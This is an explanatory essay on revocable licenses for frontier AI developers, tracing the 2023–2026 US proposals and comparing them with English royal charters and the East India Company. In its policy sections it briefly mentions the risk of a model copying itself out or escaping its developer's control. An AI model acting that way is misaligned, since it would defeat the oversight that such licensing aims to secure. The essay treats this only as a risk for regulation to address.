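# Revocable licenses as a tool for governing frontier AI developers

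## What is a revocable license, and why propose one for frontier AI developers?

A revocable license is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. It comes with conditions, and the state can withdraw it if the holder breaks them. Doctors, banks, airlines and taxi drivers work under such licenses. Since 2023, researchers, senators and the head of at least one AI company have proposed the same arrangement for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of general capability. A developer would need such a license to train or release its most powerful models.

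Rulers and legislatures have granted privileges to companies for centuries, and have sometimes withdrawn them. Most of the evidence on whether the threat of revocation works comes from this history.

### Charters, franchises, licenses and permits

A charter is a grant by a ruler or legislature that creates a corporation or gives it special rights, often a monopoly. A franchise, in the old legal sense, is the privilege that the charter grants. The US Supreme Court defined franchises as "special privileges conferred by government upon individuals" that citizens do not hold by common right. A later state court, in an opinion reproduced on vLex, quoted that definition and called the grant of such a franchise the essential thing in a charter.

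Unlike a corporate charter, a license does not bring its holder into existence. A corporation that forfeits its charter may cease to exist in law, but a bank that loses its banking license is still a company, though it may no longer take deposits.

"Permit" is nearly a synonym for "license". The law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as an agency's discretionary permission, reviewable by a court, to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. The US *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), which governs how federal agencies act, defines "license" to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter or "other form of permission".

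Whether someone may act before the agency approves matters more than whether the rule is called a license or a permit. Biber and Ruhl describe a spectrum of permits from general to specific. Under a general permit, anyone who fits the description may go ahead until the agency objects; a builder might send in a notice and start work the same week. Under a specific permit, nobody may start until the agency has reviewed and approved that particular applicant. Most proposals for frontier AI are near this stricter end.

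### How a privilege ends

| Way of ending | What happens | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The state withdraws the license before its term ends | A driver loses her license after a serious drunk-driving offense |
| Suspension | The state withdraws it for a time and restores it once the holder meets set conditions | A driver may not drive until he has passed a safety course |
| Non-renewal | The term runs out and the state grants no new one | A city lets a bus company's five-year license for a route lapse |
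| Purchase | The holder gives up the privilege in return for money | The city pays the bus company for its remaining years and runs the route itself |
| Voluntary surrender | The holder hands the license back | A driver with failing eyesight returns his license |

Revoking or suspending a license is a punishment, or at least feels like one, and the Administrative Procedure Act classes both as sanctions, alongside fines and the seizure of property. States revoked corporate charters through a separate procedure, quo warranto, a lawsuit in which the state asks by what right a corporation uses its powers. In *The State vs. The Real Estate Bank*, the Arkansas Supreme Court held that quo warranto was the proper way to seize franchises that a corporation had forfeited by misusing or not using them, "and so to end its existence".

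Buying out a privilege does not imply that its holder did anything wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that when a bridge replaced the old ferry over the Charles River in Massachusetts, the ferry's privileges ended permanently in exchange for money. Purchase can end a privilege, but a holder who expects to be paid for losing it has little reason to behave well beforehand. An agency can also narrow a license without ending it, by adding a condition or removing one permitted activity.

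### What a frontier developer does, and where a license could apply

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the work into three stages. First, the developer secures a large computing cluster with thousands of specialized chips, which it owns or rents from a cloud company. Next, it trains the model. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them using huge amounts of data. The final numbers, called the model weights, are the model. Finally, the developer deploys the model, either through a website or app it controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

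A license could apply to any of these stages. In an example from Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in them and another before offering the model to customers. A legislature could instead require a single license before training starts, with duties that continue through every later stage. It could also license only deployment and refuse the license to any model that had been trained insecurely.

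Rules should apply before release because a model can be stolen before then. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for AI approval rules, explains that a trained model's weights amount to a single computer file. Whoever obtains that file is in about the same position as the company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars producing it.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers test models with paid workers and use them internally before any wide release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never be sold at all. A developer might keep one in-house to produce inventions and sell those instead. A license required only for release would not cover such a model. This gap matters for current legislative drafting because *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill text from Representative Trahan's office, defines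 "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

Requiring permission at the development stage is unusual but has precedents. Anderljung and colleagues cite experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them in the United States. They also cite the federal program for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which requires most people who hold these agents to register, undergo security assessments and submit to inspections.

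Permissions differ in what they cover as well as in the stage at which they apply. A developer license covers the company, while model approval covers a single model, much as a driving license covers the driver and a roadworthiness test covers the car. *Certified Safe* proposes model approval, borrowing mainly from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Before a large training run, the company would need an authorization that fixes the model's details, a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities will grow, and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set the terms on which the company may deploy the model.

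Model approvals and developer licenses differ most when something goes wrong. If the state withdraws approval from one model, the company loses a product but can carry on with the next, whereas withdrawing its developer license stops its whole frontier business. Because that threat is much larger, a government may find it much harder to carry out.

### Where the proposal came from

On May 16, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Lindsey Graham wanted an agency "that issues them a license and can take it away", and asked whether the prospect of being put out of business would be an incentive. Altman replied that this should clearly be part of what an agency can do. When asked later for specific reforms, he first recommended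 a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw the license where necessary. His second recommendation was safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before deployment (for instance, whether it can copy itself out into the world), and his third was independent audits.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was for future systems, not for what models could do in 2023. Hirono could not picture a scheme that could regulate so vast a tool, and she remarked that a rule for labeling AI-generated images needed no license. Another witness, Gary Marcus, a professor and critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the one for new drugs and an agency with authority to recall products already in use. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, preferred rules for particular uses of AI, overseen by existing agencies.

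The fullest early treatment followed that July, in a paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not write on their employers' behalf. They described increasingly strict measures, from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority with the power to fine, to licenses for deployment and possibly for development. They wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and only where other approaches looked inadequate, and that it might well be excessive for the models of 2023.

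Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley turned the idea into a legislative outline in September 2023. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. An independent body would license them on condition that they manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report harmful incidents. It could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The outline would require companies to "register", which is weaker than licensing, but the Center for AI Policy, in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, took this to mean that they would have to apply for and receive a license. The outline does not mention revoking a license, the point on which Graham had pressed. It never became law, and the legislative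 tracker AGORA lists it only as a proposal in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Four other senators, led by Mitt Romney, proposed a narrower plan in April 2024. It would have placed the hardware, development and deployment of only the largest models under federal oversight, according to the announcement from Senator Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

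The campaign group ControlAI, in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, supplied numbers. Its brief, written after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, proposes three licenses:

- a training license for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train (a FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers);
- a compute license for cloud providers and data centers that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, who would have to track their hardware and know their customers;
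- an application license for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model, with automatic approval where the product closely resembles one already licensed.

The first figure is an amount of computation and the second is a speed. A data center running at exactly 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. Frontier training runs take months, so the compute license would cover even operators far too small to train a frontier model in that time. ControlAI would also ban some things outright, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI. The brief has no procedure for revoking a license, but it proposes a board that could order dangerous models shut down.

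Thresholds of this kind are easy to administer but also easy to get wrong. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using computing power as a first filter, but warned that better data and algorithms can produce leading performance with less computing power.

By 2025 Sam Altman, the industry's most prominent supporter of licensing, had changed his position. On May 8 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew reported in *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). He now wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down," according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* of the hearing (2025). In September 2026 the US government did review OpenAI's Astra model ahead of its release, but the review was voluntary, as Axios noted in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

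### The argument for licensing

The case for licensing frontier AI developers begins with the limits of punishment. Fines and lawsuits deter a company when money can repair the harm and the company can pay for it. Supporters of licensing worry about other harms, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. A company can't lose more than it owns, however many people it injures. Some mistakes also can't be reversed, and no penalty can retrieve a model's weights once copies have spread online. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

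If punishment would come too late, the state has to act before the harm, and a license lets it do so. The company may not proceed until it shows that it meets the safety standard. Applicants also have to give the regulator information that no agency would otherwise see.

If the state can only grant permission, it controls a developer only at the time of the grant. Developers keep discovering abilities and faults in models they have already released, and Smith thought it likely that many would turn up new dangers even after careful testing. The important license conditions therefore apply for years: guarding the model weights, monitoring use, and reporting incidents. A company that already has its license needs a continuing reason to meet them. Fines help, but a rich company can treat them as a cost of doing business more easily than it can the loss of its license.

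Each step of this argument has critics, and some of the best objections come from supporters of licensing. The state can shut a firm or a person out of a market without any license to revoke. Anderljung and colleagues note, for example, that US securities regulators can bar people from serving as directors of public companies. A license also requires firms to get permission first and gives the state information, but these benefits may or may not justify the burden. Biber and Ruhl describe permits as barriers to entry. Paperwork and legal fees fall hardest on small firms, while an established company gets its second permit much more easily than its first. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggest subsidies for smaller developers. They also fear that rules written too early would entrench the wrong tests.

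As a rule of thumb, Biber and Ruhl favor case-by-case permits where the possible harm is large and close scrutiny can reduce it. Frontier AI meets the first condition if the warnings about catastrophe are even partly right. Whether it meets the second depends on how well anyone can test a model. In January 2024, Smith described the science of testing models as very much in its infancy.

The final step, withdrawing the license, received the least attention. Graham and Altman agreed on it in a few seconds, and neither asked whether an agency with the power to put OpenAI out of business would ever use it. Two years later, Altman told senators that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. It is unclear whether any government would withdraw the license of a company with that many users.

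## How did the English Crown take back charters, and what went wrong?

In the seventeenth century, English kings took charters, or the use of them, from bodies that many people depended on: the country's main cloth exporters, the company that ran Virginia, the City of London and the Massachusetts colony. No charter holder could safely assume that the king would hold back. But James I himself reversed one of these four revocations within three years, and Parliament reversed another within seven.

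### Why rulers granted monopolies

Early modern rulers sold privileges partly because they were short of money. English monarchs could grant exclusive trading rights without the consent of Parliament, which they needed for new taxes. The Levant Company, which had the sole right to trade with Venice and Turkey, owed Elizabeth I £4,000 a year, according to *The Relations of the Crown to Trade under James I* (Durham, 1898). James, who succeeded her in 1603, soon ran into debt and needed such payments even more.

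Companies also carried out policy in places the Crown could not reach. Paul (2023) describes them as acting on behalf of the state and sometimes instead of it. English merchants abroad relied on their company for protection. After James made peace with Spain in 1604, merchants formed a company for the Spanish trade, but the House of Commons disliked its patent (a royal grant of rights). James revoked the patent in 1606, and Parliament opened the trade to everyone. The merchants in Spain then had no organization to defend them against Spanish officials and the Inquisition, and James would not risk a quarrel on their behalf. James also opened the trade with Turkey after the Levant Company surrendered its charter, and by 1605 that trade was in such disorder that the merchants asked him for a new company.

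Other grants were rewards, such as the patents that let courtiers supervise a trade and keep the fines. In 1603 James issued a proclamation annulling Elizabeth's monopolies, but he took no steps to enforce it and soon gave the Duke of Lennox a new patent over fines in the cloth trade. *Interlopers and Disorderly Brethren at the Stade Mart* recounts that the Merchant Adventurers, a company that exported cloth to the Low Countries and Germany, also received their 1564 charter partly as a reward for supporting royal diplomacy.

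### What the Crown wrote into charters

The best evidence on the terms of these grants comes from Kaja's *Essays in law and finance* (2026). Kaja started from the Privy Council Office's list of 1,045 royal charters, found 316 of them, and kept the 260 whose text was complete enough to verify. These date from 1155 to 2021.

Kaja then checked each charter for particular clauses. Under a revocation clause, a company could lose its charter for breaching it. An expropriation clause, in Kaja's sense, let the Crown demand assets from the company, most often a payment in gold or silver. The Massachusetts Bay charter of 1629, for example, reserved a fifth of any gold and silver ore for the king. Nearly every charter that granted a monopoly also set penalties for outsiders who ignored the monopoly.

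Kaja calls revocation and expropriation clauses routine, which seems too strong. The study gives no percentages, but its running totals stay below 50 for each clause, so each appeared in fewer than one charter in five. Kaja also doesn't count the clauses that let the Crown supervise a company directly. Expropriation clauses became rarer over the centuries, while revocation clauses stayed about as common.

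Among the 50 companies and banks in the sample, the best predictors of a revocation clause were the charter's geographic reach and its length. The East India Company's charter of 1600, for instance, was nearly three times the average length. Kaja suggests that the Crown stated the threat of revocation explicitly where distance made a company hard to supervise. This reading is reasonable, but the group is small and the sample favors institutions that survived and kept their records. Schools and universities tend to do both, and they account for 107 of the 260 charters. Short-lived companies left fewer papers, so the study probably misses many of the firms that lost their charters.

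### How the Crown took a charter to court

A charter did not need a revocation clause for the king to take it back. English judges accepted that a corporation could forfeit its privileges by misusing them. The Crown usually asked first for a voluntary surrender, often with the promise of a new charter on stricter terms. If the holder refused, the Crown's lawyers could bring quo warranto, which by the seventeenth century worked roughly as follows:

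1. The attorney general filed a complaint, called an information, in the Court of King's Bench. It listed the privileges that the Crown was challenging.
2. The court summoned the corporation. If nobody appeared, the Crown could win by default.
3. The corporation answered by showing its charter. It had to prove its right to each privilege, and the Crown did not have to disprove it.
4. The attorney general replied that the charter had never covered the privilege, or that the corporation had forfeited it through misuse.
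5. The judges ruled. They could forbid a single privilege, or order the seizure of all the corporation's liberties into the king's hands.

A writ of scire facias (Latin for "cause to know") challenged the grant itself. The Court of Chancery kept the official copies of royal grants. Under the writ, a sheriff warned the holder to appear and show why the court should not cancel the grant. The Crown could argue that the holder had misled the king to obtain the grant or had broken its conditions. If the sheriff reported twice that he could not find the holder, the court could treat the holder's failure to appear as a default.

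*Refraiming Corporate Purpose* (Kaja, 2024) quotes the Privy Council Office as saying that a court can still declare a royal charter forfeit only through scire facias. Such cases have been very rare, and Kaja found no revocation by the Crown since the reign of Charles II, who died in 1685.

These procedures gave the charter holder a hearing, but the king could dismiss the judges. They were also slow, and James I did not always wait for them.

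### Four revocations

| Holder | Ground | Procedure | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant Adventurers, 1614 | Refused to make way for a plan to export only finished cloth | Royal proclamation | A new company led by William Cockayne | Exports fell; James restored the old company in 1617 |
| Virginia Company, 1624 | Mismanagement of the colony | Royal inquiry, then quo warranto | Direct royal government | Royal rule lasted until 1776 |
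| City of London, 1683 | Unlawful market tolls and a petition critical of the king | Quo warranto | Officials chosen by the king | Parliament reversed the judgment in 1690 |
| Massachusetts Bay, 1684 | Coining money, defying English trade laws | Quo warranto, then scire facias | A royal governor without an elected assembly | Revolt in 1689; new charter in 1691 |

Cloth was England's chief export, and the Merchant Adventurers sold most of theirs undyed to foreigners, who finished it and kept the profit. Cockayne, a London alderman, proposed to dye and finish the cloth in England, and promised King James £40,000 in new customs revenue. In July 1614 James banned the export of undyed broadcloth, starting in November. He expected the Merchant Adventurers to give up their charter by then, but they refused.

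James sued to cancel the Merchant Adventurers' charter, then lost patience with the lawsuit. In *A Proclamation prohibiting the Merchant Adventurers Charter* (December 1614), he conceded that even in a clear case a court must observe "due forms & times", but argued that time was "exceeding precious" and that Cockayne's new company could not trade with confidence while the old one kept its charter. He therefore forbade the Merchant Adventurers to use it, with immediate effect and on pain of imprisonment. The same proclamation records that he had licensed the new exporters to ship undyed cloth in the meantime, although he had set out to end that trade.

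The revocation worked legally but was a commercial disaster. Few of the richer Merchant Adventurers joined the new company, and many of its own subscribers never paid the money they had pledged. In 1615 the new company could not buy enough of the cloth that English weavers brought to market, so exports and prices fell. The Dutch had also banned imports of finished English cloth. James gave the old company its trade back in August 1617, with *A proclamation for restoring the ancient Merchants Aduenturers to their former trade*. He had always had the power to remove the exporters, but he had no substitute operator, a body able to take over the service when its provider loses the license.

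In Virginia, a replacement for the charter holder was available, and the case against the holder was stronger. The Virginia Company told the king that by the end of 1618 it had spent more than £80,000 of its shareholders' money and owed about £5,000, and that about 600 settlers were alive, according to the statement reproduced in Minnesota State's *Defense of Virginia Charter*. In 1622 an attack by the Powhatan killed hundreds of colonists. In April 1623 Alderman Johnson, an officer of the company, asked James for a royal inquiry in the *Petition from Alderman Johnson, et al., to King James I*. Macmillan's *From Private Company to Royal Government* recounts that the investigators found disease and mismanagement had killed more colonists than the raids had.

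James offered the Virginia Company a new charter that would have put the Crown in charge. The company delayed and then refused, according to Chronicles of America. The Crown then challenged the existing charter through quo warranto proceedings, and King's Bench ruled against the company in the spring of 1624. That August, the king appointed Sir Francis Wyatt governor of Virginia, in a commission reproduced by NPS History. Wyatt had already governed for the company since 1621, so the settlers kept the same governor, while the shareholders in London bore most of the loss. The company had also been close to financial collapse, which made it much easier to replace than a thriving business would have been.

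Charles II instead used quo warranto to gain control over who chose London's juries. In November 1681 a grand jury picked by the City's elected sheriffs had refused to indict the Earl of Shaftesbury, the leader of the opposition, for treason. The attorney general could hardly plead the king's motive in court, so he accused the City of charging unlawful tolls in its markets and of printing a petition that insulted the king. Before the judges ruled, Charles made Edmund Saunders, who had helped draft the Crown's pleadings, chief justice of the court. The Crown won in June 1683. Charles offered to let the City keep its charter if it gave him a veto over its mayor and sheriffs. When it finally refused, he ran it through officials he chose.

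London's defeat convinced other towns that the threat was real, and many surrendered their charters without a trial. The pressure sometimes started outside the court. Once a ruler is known to revoke charters, rivals have a reason to bring him accusations. Patterson (2022), in *Urban Government and the Early Stuart State*, cites the historian Paul Halliday's finding that local initiative played a key part in the later Stuarts' use of quo warranto. Cockayne had likewise gained from the attack on the Merchant Adventurers, and the complaint against the Virginia Company's leaders came from one of its own officers.

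The Massachusetts Bay Company was harder for English courts to reach because its founders had moved the company and its charter to New England. They could do this because the charter did not specify where the company should meet. There they set up a mint, passed laws that conflicted with England's, and resisted the Navigation Acts, which restricted colonial trade to England's advantage. When the Crown brought quo warranto in 1683, an English sheriff could not serve the writ in Boston, and the deadline for an answer passed before the colony could respond. The Crown then used another writ, scire facias. In October 1684 Chancery refused the colony more time and canceled the charter.

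Charles's successor, James II, merged the colony into a Dominion of New England with a royal governor, Edmund Andros, and no elected assembly. Andros questioned land titles that were based on the old charter and pressed farmers to pay for new ones. In April 1689, after news arrived that James had lost his throne, Bostonians jailed Andros. The charter of 1691 restored the assembly but let the king choose the governor.

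Kaja treats Massachusetts as proof that the Crown enforced the purposes in its charters. The dispute took some 22 years, and Kaja argues that a king who only wanted to crush political resistance would have chosen something quicker than a lawsuit. This is partly persuasive, because the colony had plainly exceeded its charter and the Crown had spent years demanding that it comply. But Charles was using the same kind of lawsuit against London in the same years for openly political ends. He could easily have had both a lawful ground and a political motive for suing Massachusetts, and much of the delay came from the distance across the Atlantic.

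### What judges and Parliament limited

English courts and Parliament restrained royal monopolies in this period mostly by limiting what the Crown could grant. In the leading case, *Darcy v. Allein*, Edward Darcy, a groom of Elizabeth's privy chamber, had a patent that gave him the sole right to make, import and sell playing cards in England. Thomas Allein, a London haberdasher, sold cards anyway, and Darcy sued. King's Bench found for Allein in 1603. According to the lawyer Edward Coke's later report of the case, the judges reasoned that a monopoly raises the price, lowers the quality and takes work from people who already practice the trade. They also reasoned that the queen must have been deceived when she made the grant, because she had meant it to serve the public. This last argument let judges void a royal grant without accusing the monarch of wrongdoing.

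The House of Commons wanted to go further. According to Durham, it passed a bill in 1604 to open all foreign trade, with scarcely forty members against, but the bill stalled in the Lords. Parliament passed a narrower act in 1606, opening trade with Spain, Portugal and France, but James still chartered a new company for the French trade in 1611.

The Statute of Monopolies of 1624 went further by declaring monopolies contrary to law, subjecting them to trial in the ordinary courts, and letting anyone harmed by one claim triple damages. It kept an exception for new inventions, with patents of up to 14 years, which became the basis of English patent law. It also exempted towns, craft guilds and companies of merchants, so a corporation could still hold the sole right to a trade even though an individual courtier no longer could. Charles I used this gap in the 1630s to incorporate a company of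 soapmakers who paid him a fee on every ton.

Neither the ruling nor the statute protected a company from losing its charter. If anything, they weakened its position by giving competitors new legal arguments against it. Its main protection was the right to a hearing, but James had bypassed that right in 1614, and it offered less protection once Charles II chose the chief justice to suit his case.

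### The price of easy revocation

In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that this freedom to cancel had hurt the Crown itself, because others will not rely on the promises of a ruler strong enough to rewrite any bargain. The Stuart kings forced subjects to lend, repaid late or not at all, sold monopolies that violated existing rights, and dismissed judges who resisted them. Lenders and investors therefore withheld their money or charged heavily for the risk.

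The same logic applies to the sale of a charter. Suppose a charter brings in £1,000 a year, and investors can earn 5 percent elsewhere. If it is certain to last forever, it is worth £20,000 to them. If each year begins with a one-in-ten chance that the king will cancel it, it is worth only £6,000. The king therefore loses most of what he could have charged for the charter, even if he never cancels it. Investors will also avoid ships, forts and warehouses that take many years to pay for themselves.

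North and Weingast saw the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, as the turning point. Parliament gained firm control over taxes and spending, and judges later gained security in their posts. North and Weingast concluded that lenders now trusted the state to pay. By their figures, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest on new government loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s.

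Later scholars have disputed both the timing and the mechanism in North and Weingast's account. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the British government's borrowing costs stayed high and erratic for decades after 1688 and moved mainly with wars. Gregory Clark (1996) examined returns on farmland and rent charges since the sixteenth century, found no break at the Revolution, and argued that English private property had been secure long before. North and Weingast also assumed a long constitutional battle between Crown and Parliament, whereas *"Free Passage" for the "King's True Liegemen"* (2024) finds that the Privy Council, Parliament and the public negotiated over trade privileges, with some success, until the 1630s.

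Parliament was also willing to end privileges itself, and after the Revolution it abolished the Merchant Adventurers' monopoly by statute. Companies could therefore still have their privileges revoked, but this required a majority vote in both houses, which was harder to arrange than a royal proclamation.

The objections seriously weaken the claim that 1688 suddenly made credit cheap, but they weaken the point about charters less. Clark's evidence concerns land, which the king could not normally take back, whereas a charter was a royal favor from the start. Dan Bogart (2011) studied something closer to charters, the rights that Crown and Parliament gave to promoters who improved roads and rivers. Those rights became more secure after the Revolution, and investment in such projects rose sharply from the mid-1690s. Other causes may have contributed, but the rise is what one would expect if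 fear of losing a grant had held investors back.

These cases show that a threat to revoke a charter can be credible and still do harm. The towns that surrendered their charters after 1683 believed the threat, and they gave up their independence from the king. The cloth exporters could see by December 1614 that James was serious, but weavers still lost sales. Revocation did the least damage in Virginia, where a public inquiry had found serious failings and a working governor was already in place.

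The Crown's abuse of the power also helped to destroy it. When Parliament reversed the judgment against London in 1690, it provided that the City could never again forfeit its liberties for any misdeed, past or future. Quo warranto survived, but in the eighteenth century litigants used it against hundreds of individual mayors, aldermen and burgesses, as Capper, McCormick and Dawson (2025) show in *Quo Warranto and the Borough Office Holder, 1700–1792*. The aim was still political, since the litigants wanted to strike them off the register of parliamentary voters.

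## Why did Britain need more than two centuries to end the East India Company's privileges?

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on the last day of 1600, and the company ceased to exist in June 1874. For most of that time the state could lawfully end its privileges, usually on two or three years' notice. Kings and ministers repeatedly considered doing so, but they generally concluded that they needed the company's money, and later its army and officials, more than they disliked its monopoly. Parliament eventually removed the privileges one at a time, and shareholders drew dividends until the spring of 1874.

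### Charters the king could cancel

The charter of 1600 gave a group of London merchants the sole right to English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Strait of Magellan, an area that included all of maritime Asia. The grant was for fifteen years, but the Crown could end it sooner on two years' notice if the trade did not profit the realm. In 1609 James I made the grant indefinite and kept a notice clause. *The Government of India* (Ilbert, 1922) gives the new notice period as three years, while *Securing the East India Monopoly* (Bogart, 2014) gives it as two.

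The Crown could give notice if the grant did not profit the king or the country, without proving that the company had broken any rule, but no king did so before the 1690s. The Stuarts found it more rewarding to license interlopers, traders who entered the company's territory. James I licensed three groups of them between 1604 and 1617, and the East India and Levant companies had to buy out the third. Charles I licensed a rival syndicate, the Courteen Association, in 1635 and received £10,000 of its stock. The association's ships robbed Indian vessels, and Indian authorities then seized the East India Company's goods and jailed its agents. By Bogart's count, governments authorized interlopers in 9 percent of the years from 1600 to 1701 and in none from 1702 to 1760.

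Kings also borrowed from the company, sometimes without its consent. In 1641 Charles I took its stock of pepper, worth £63,283, and promised to pay in installments. About half the debt was never repaid. The company lent £65,000 to the governments that followed his execution, and lost nearly all of it when the monarchy returned in 1660. In 1681 a rival group with £1 million in pledged capital asked Charles II for a charter. The company's governor, Josiah Child, gave the king 10,000 guineas and promised the same every New Year, and Charles turned the rivals down.

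The notice clause therefore gave the directors a strong reason to please the king but hardly any reason to behave well in Asia, since no king invoked it over their conduct there.

### The tax default, the bribes and the £2 million rival

Child's friendship with the Stuarts became a liability once James II lost his throne. The company's opponents, some of them former directors, were close to the Whigs, the party most hostile to James. In 1692 the House of Commons asked William III to give the company notice, as its charters allowed, but he did nothing.

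The company then gave its enemies a better opportunity by missing a tax payment. Parliament had taxed the company's stock at 5 percent of its value, about £35,000 in all, and under the tax act, missing the first quarterly payment made the company's charters void. William did not have to revoke them, but he chose to reverse the penalty. A new charter of October 7, 1693 restored the old grants, with some changes to the shareholders' voting rights, and left Child in place. The king could end this charter, too, on three years' notice.

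In the spring of 1695, the Commons investigated how the company had won back its charter. Witnesses supported the charge that the company had spent more than £200,000, nearly six times the tax on its stock, to win over the king and members of Parliament. The scandal damaged the company's reputation but did not end its monopoly.

The East India Company lost its monopoly because the government needed money for war. In 1697 the government spent £7.9 million and collected £3.3 million in taxes, according to Bogart (2017), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*. King William let it be known that he expected a loan. The company offered £500,000 at 4 percent interest. A rival syndicate offered £2 million at 8 percent, on condition that it received the monopoly, and Parliament accepted in 1698. Charles Montagu, the Whig chancellor of the exchequer, devised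 the plan. According to the legal digest *The Government of India*, everyone who lent money joined a new body called the General Society, whose members could trade separately or pool their money. Most chose to pool it and formed a new East India Company. The old company got its three years' notice and had to stop trading by September 29, 1701.

For once the state had used the clause as written, and investors took it seriously. The old company's share price fell from 95 percent of its Dutch competitor's in 1685 to 11 percent in 1697. By 1703 the company owed about £400,000 more than it owned.

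The old company survived anyway. It used its forts and agents in India to obstruct its new rival and spent heavily on the elections of 1698 and 1701. An act of 1700 prolonged its legal existence. Party politics also helped. In the Parliament of 1690–95, Tories made up 59 percent of the members who acted for the company and 24 percent of those who acted against it. The Whigs were stronger when the rival won its charter, but when the Tories recovered in 1701, the old company forced the new one into a merger. The two companies lent Queen Anne £1.2 million without interest in 1708, and the following year a single United Company held the monopoly.

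Parliament revoked the monopoly and gave it to another company, but eleven years later the original holder had a share in it again. The rival had brought money to London but had no working trade in Asia, so the old company was worth more as a partner than dissolved.

### A debt that Parliament had to repay first

Parliament's acts protected the company better than the royal charters had. Each act named a date before which the monopoly could not end. After that date, Parliament had to give three years' notice and repay everything the government owed the company. The government could rarely afford to repay this debt, which came to £3.2 million after 1708, or about 61 percent of its revenue for 1710.

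*The Legal and Political Foundations of Permanent Capital* describes the loan of 1698 as redeemable in theory but not in practice, which slightly overstates the case. In 1730, merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool offered to pay off the whole £3.2 million debt in five installments by 1735. They proposed a new company that would hold the monopoly but license any trader who paid a fee. The Commons rejected their petition by 223 votes to 138. The existing company paid the king £200,000, accepted less interest on the debt, and kept its monopoly until at least 1769. In 1744 it lent another £1 million, at 3 percent, for an extension to at least 1780.

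The vote of 1730 was a political choice as much as a financial necessity. Robert Walpole, the prime minister, had close ties to the big London companies, and the East India Company cultivated his party, the Whigs. Seven or eight of the company's directors sat in the Commons during the Parliament of 1734–41, and on average three-quarters of them were Whigs.

Bogart finds that from 1744 onward governments kept to the dates they had agreed. Parliament left the trading privileges alone until 1781, and then changed or renewed them only as each term ran out. This was a great improvement for the company over Stuart rule, when any new royal favorite might get a license. Better tax collection helped, and so did a new kind of government bond that let ministers borrow from the public in wartime instead of pressing the company for money.

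When a privilege has a fixed term, the holder has to win a new vote to keep it, so a government that wants to end it doesn't have to start the process itself. In the first half of the eighteenth century, ministers wasted much of this advantage because they used each renewal to ask what the company would pay and hardly looked at what it did abroad.

### Too useful to close

The company's role abroad changed after 1757, when Robert Clive, one of its officers, defeated the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. In 1765 the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It now governed one of the richest regions of India, and the British government wanted a share of the revenue. From 1767 the government required the company to pay it £400,000 a year, which gave the Treasury a direct interest in the conquests.

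The money soon ran short. War in India was expensive, and a famine killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people, according to *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, a 2026 essay by the historian William Dalrymple in DT Next. In June 1772 a London banker who had speculated in the company's stock fled his creditors and set off a financial crisis. By autumn the directors were asking the government for a rescue.

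The company could not pay its bills and was in no position to refuse conditions, so the government had more leverage over it than any earlier government had. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and let it ship tea directly to the American colonies, which led to the Boston Tea Party. The Regulating Act of the same year reorganized the government of Bengal and set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta, but left the trade monopoly intact. The company had repaid the loan by 1777.

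Ministers had several reasons for stopping there. Duties on the company's trade supplied 7.5 percent of government revenue in 1770. Many members of Parliament also stood to lose if the company failed. Dalrymple says around 40 percent of them owned its stock, though that is a fairly weak tie. By Bogart's stricter count, 57 members, about a tenth of the House, represented the company's interests in 1784. The lack of anyone to replace the company probably mattered more. The British state had no officials of its own in Bengal who could collect taxes, run courts or pay an army of Indian soldiers.

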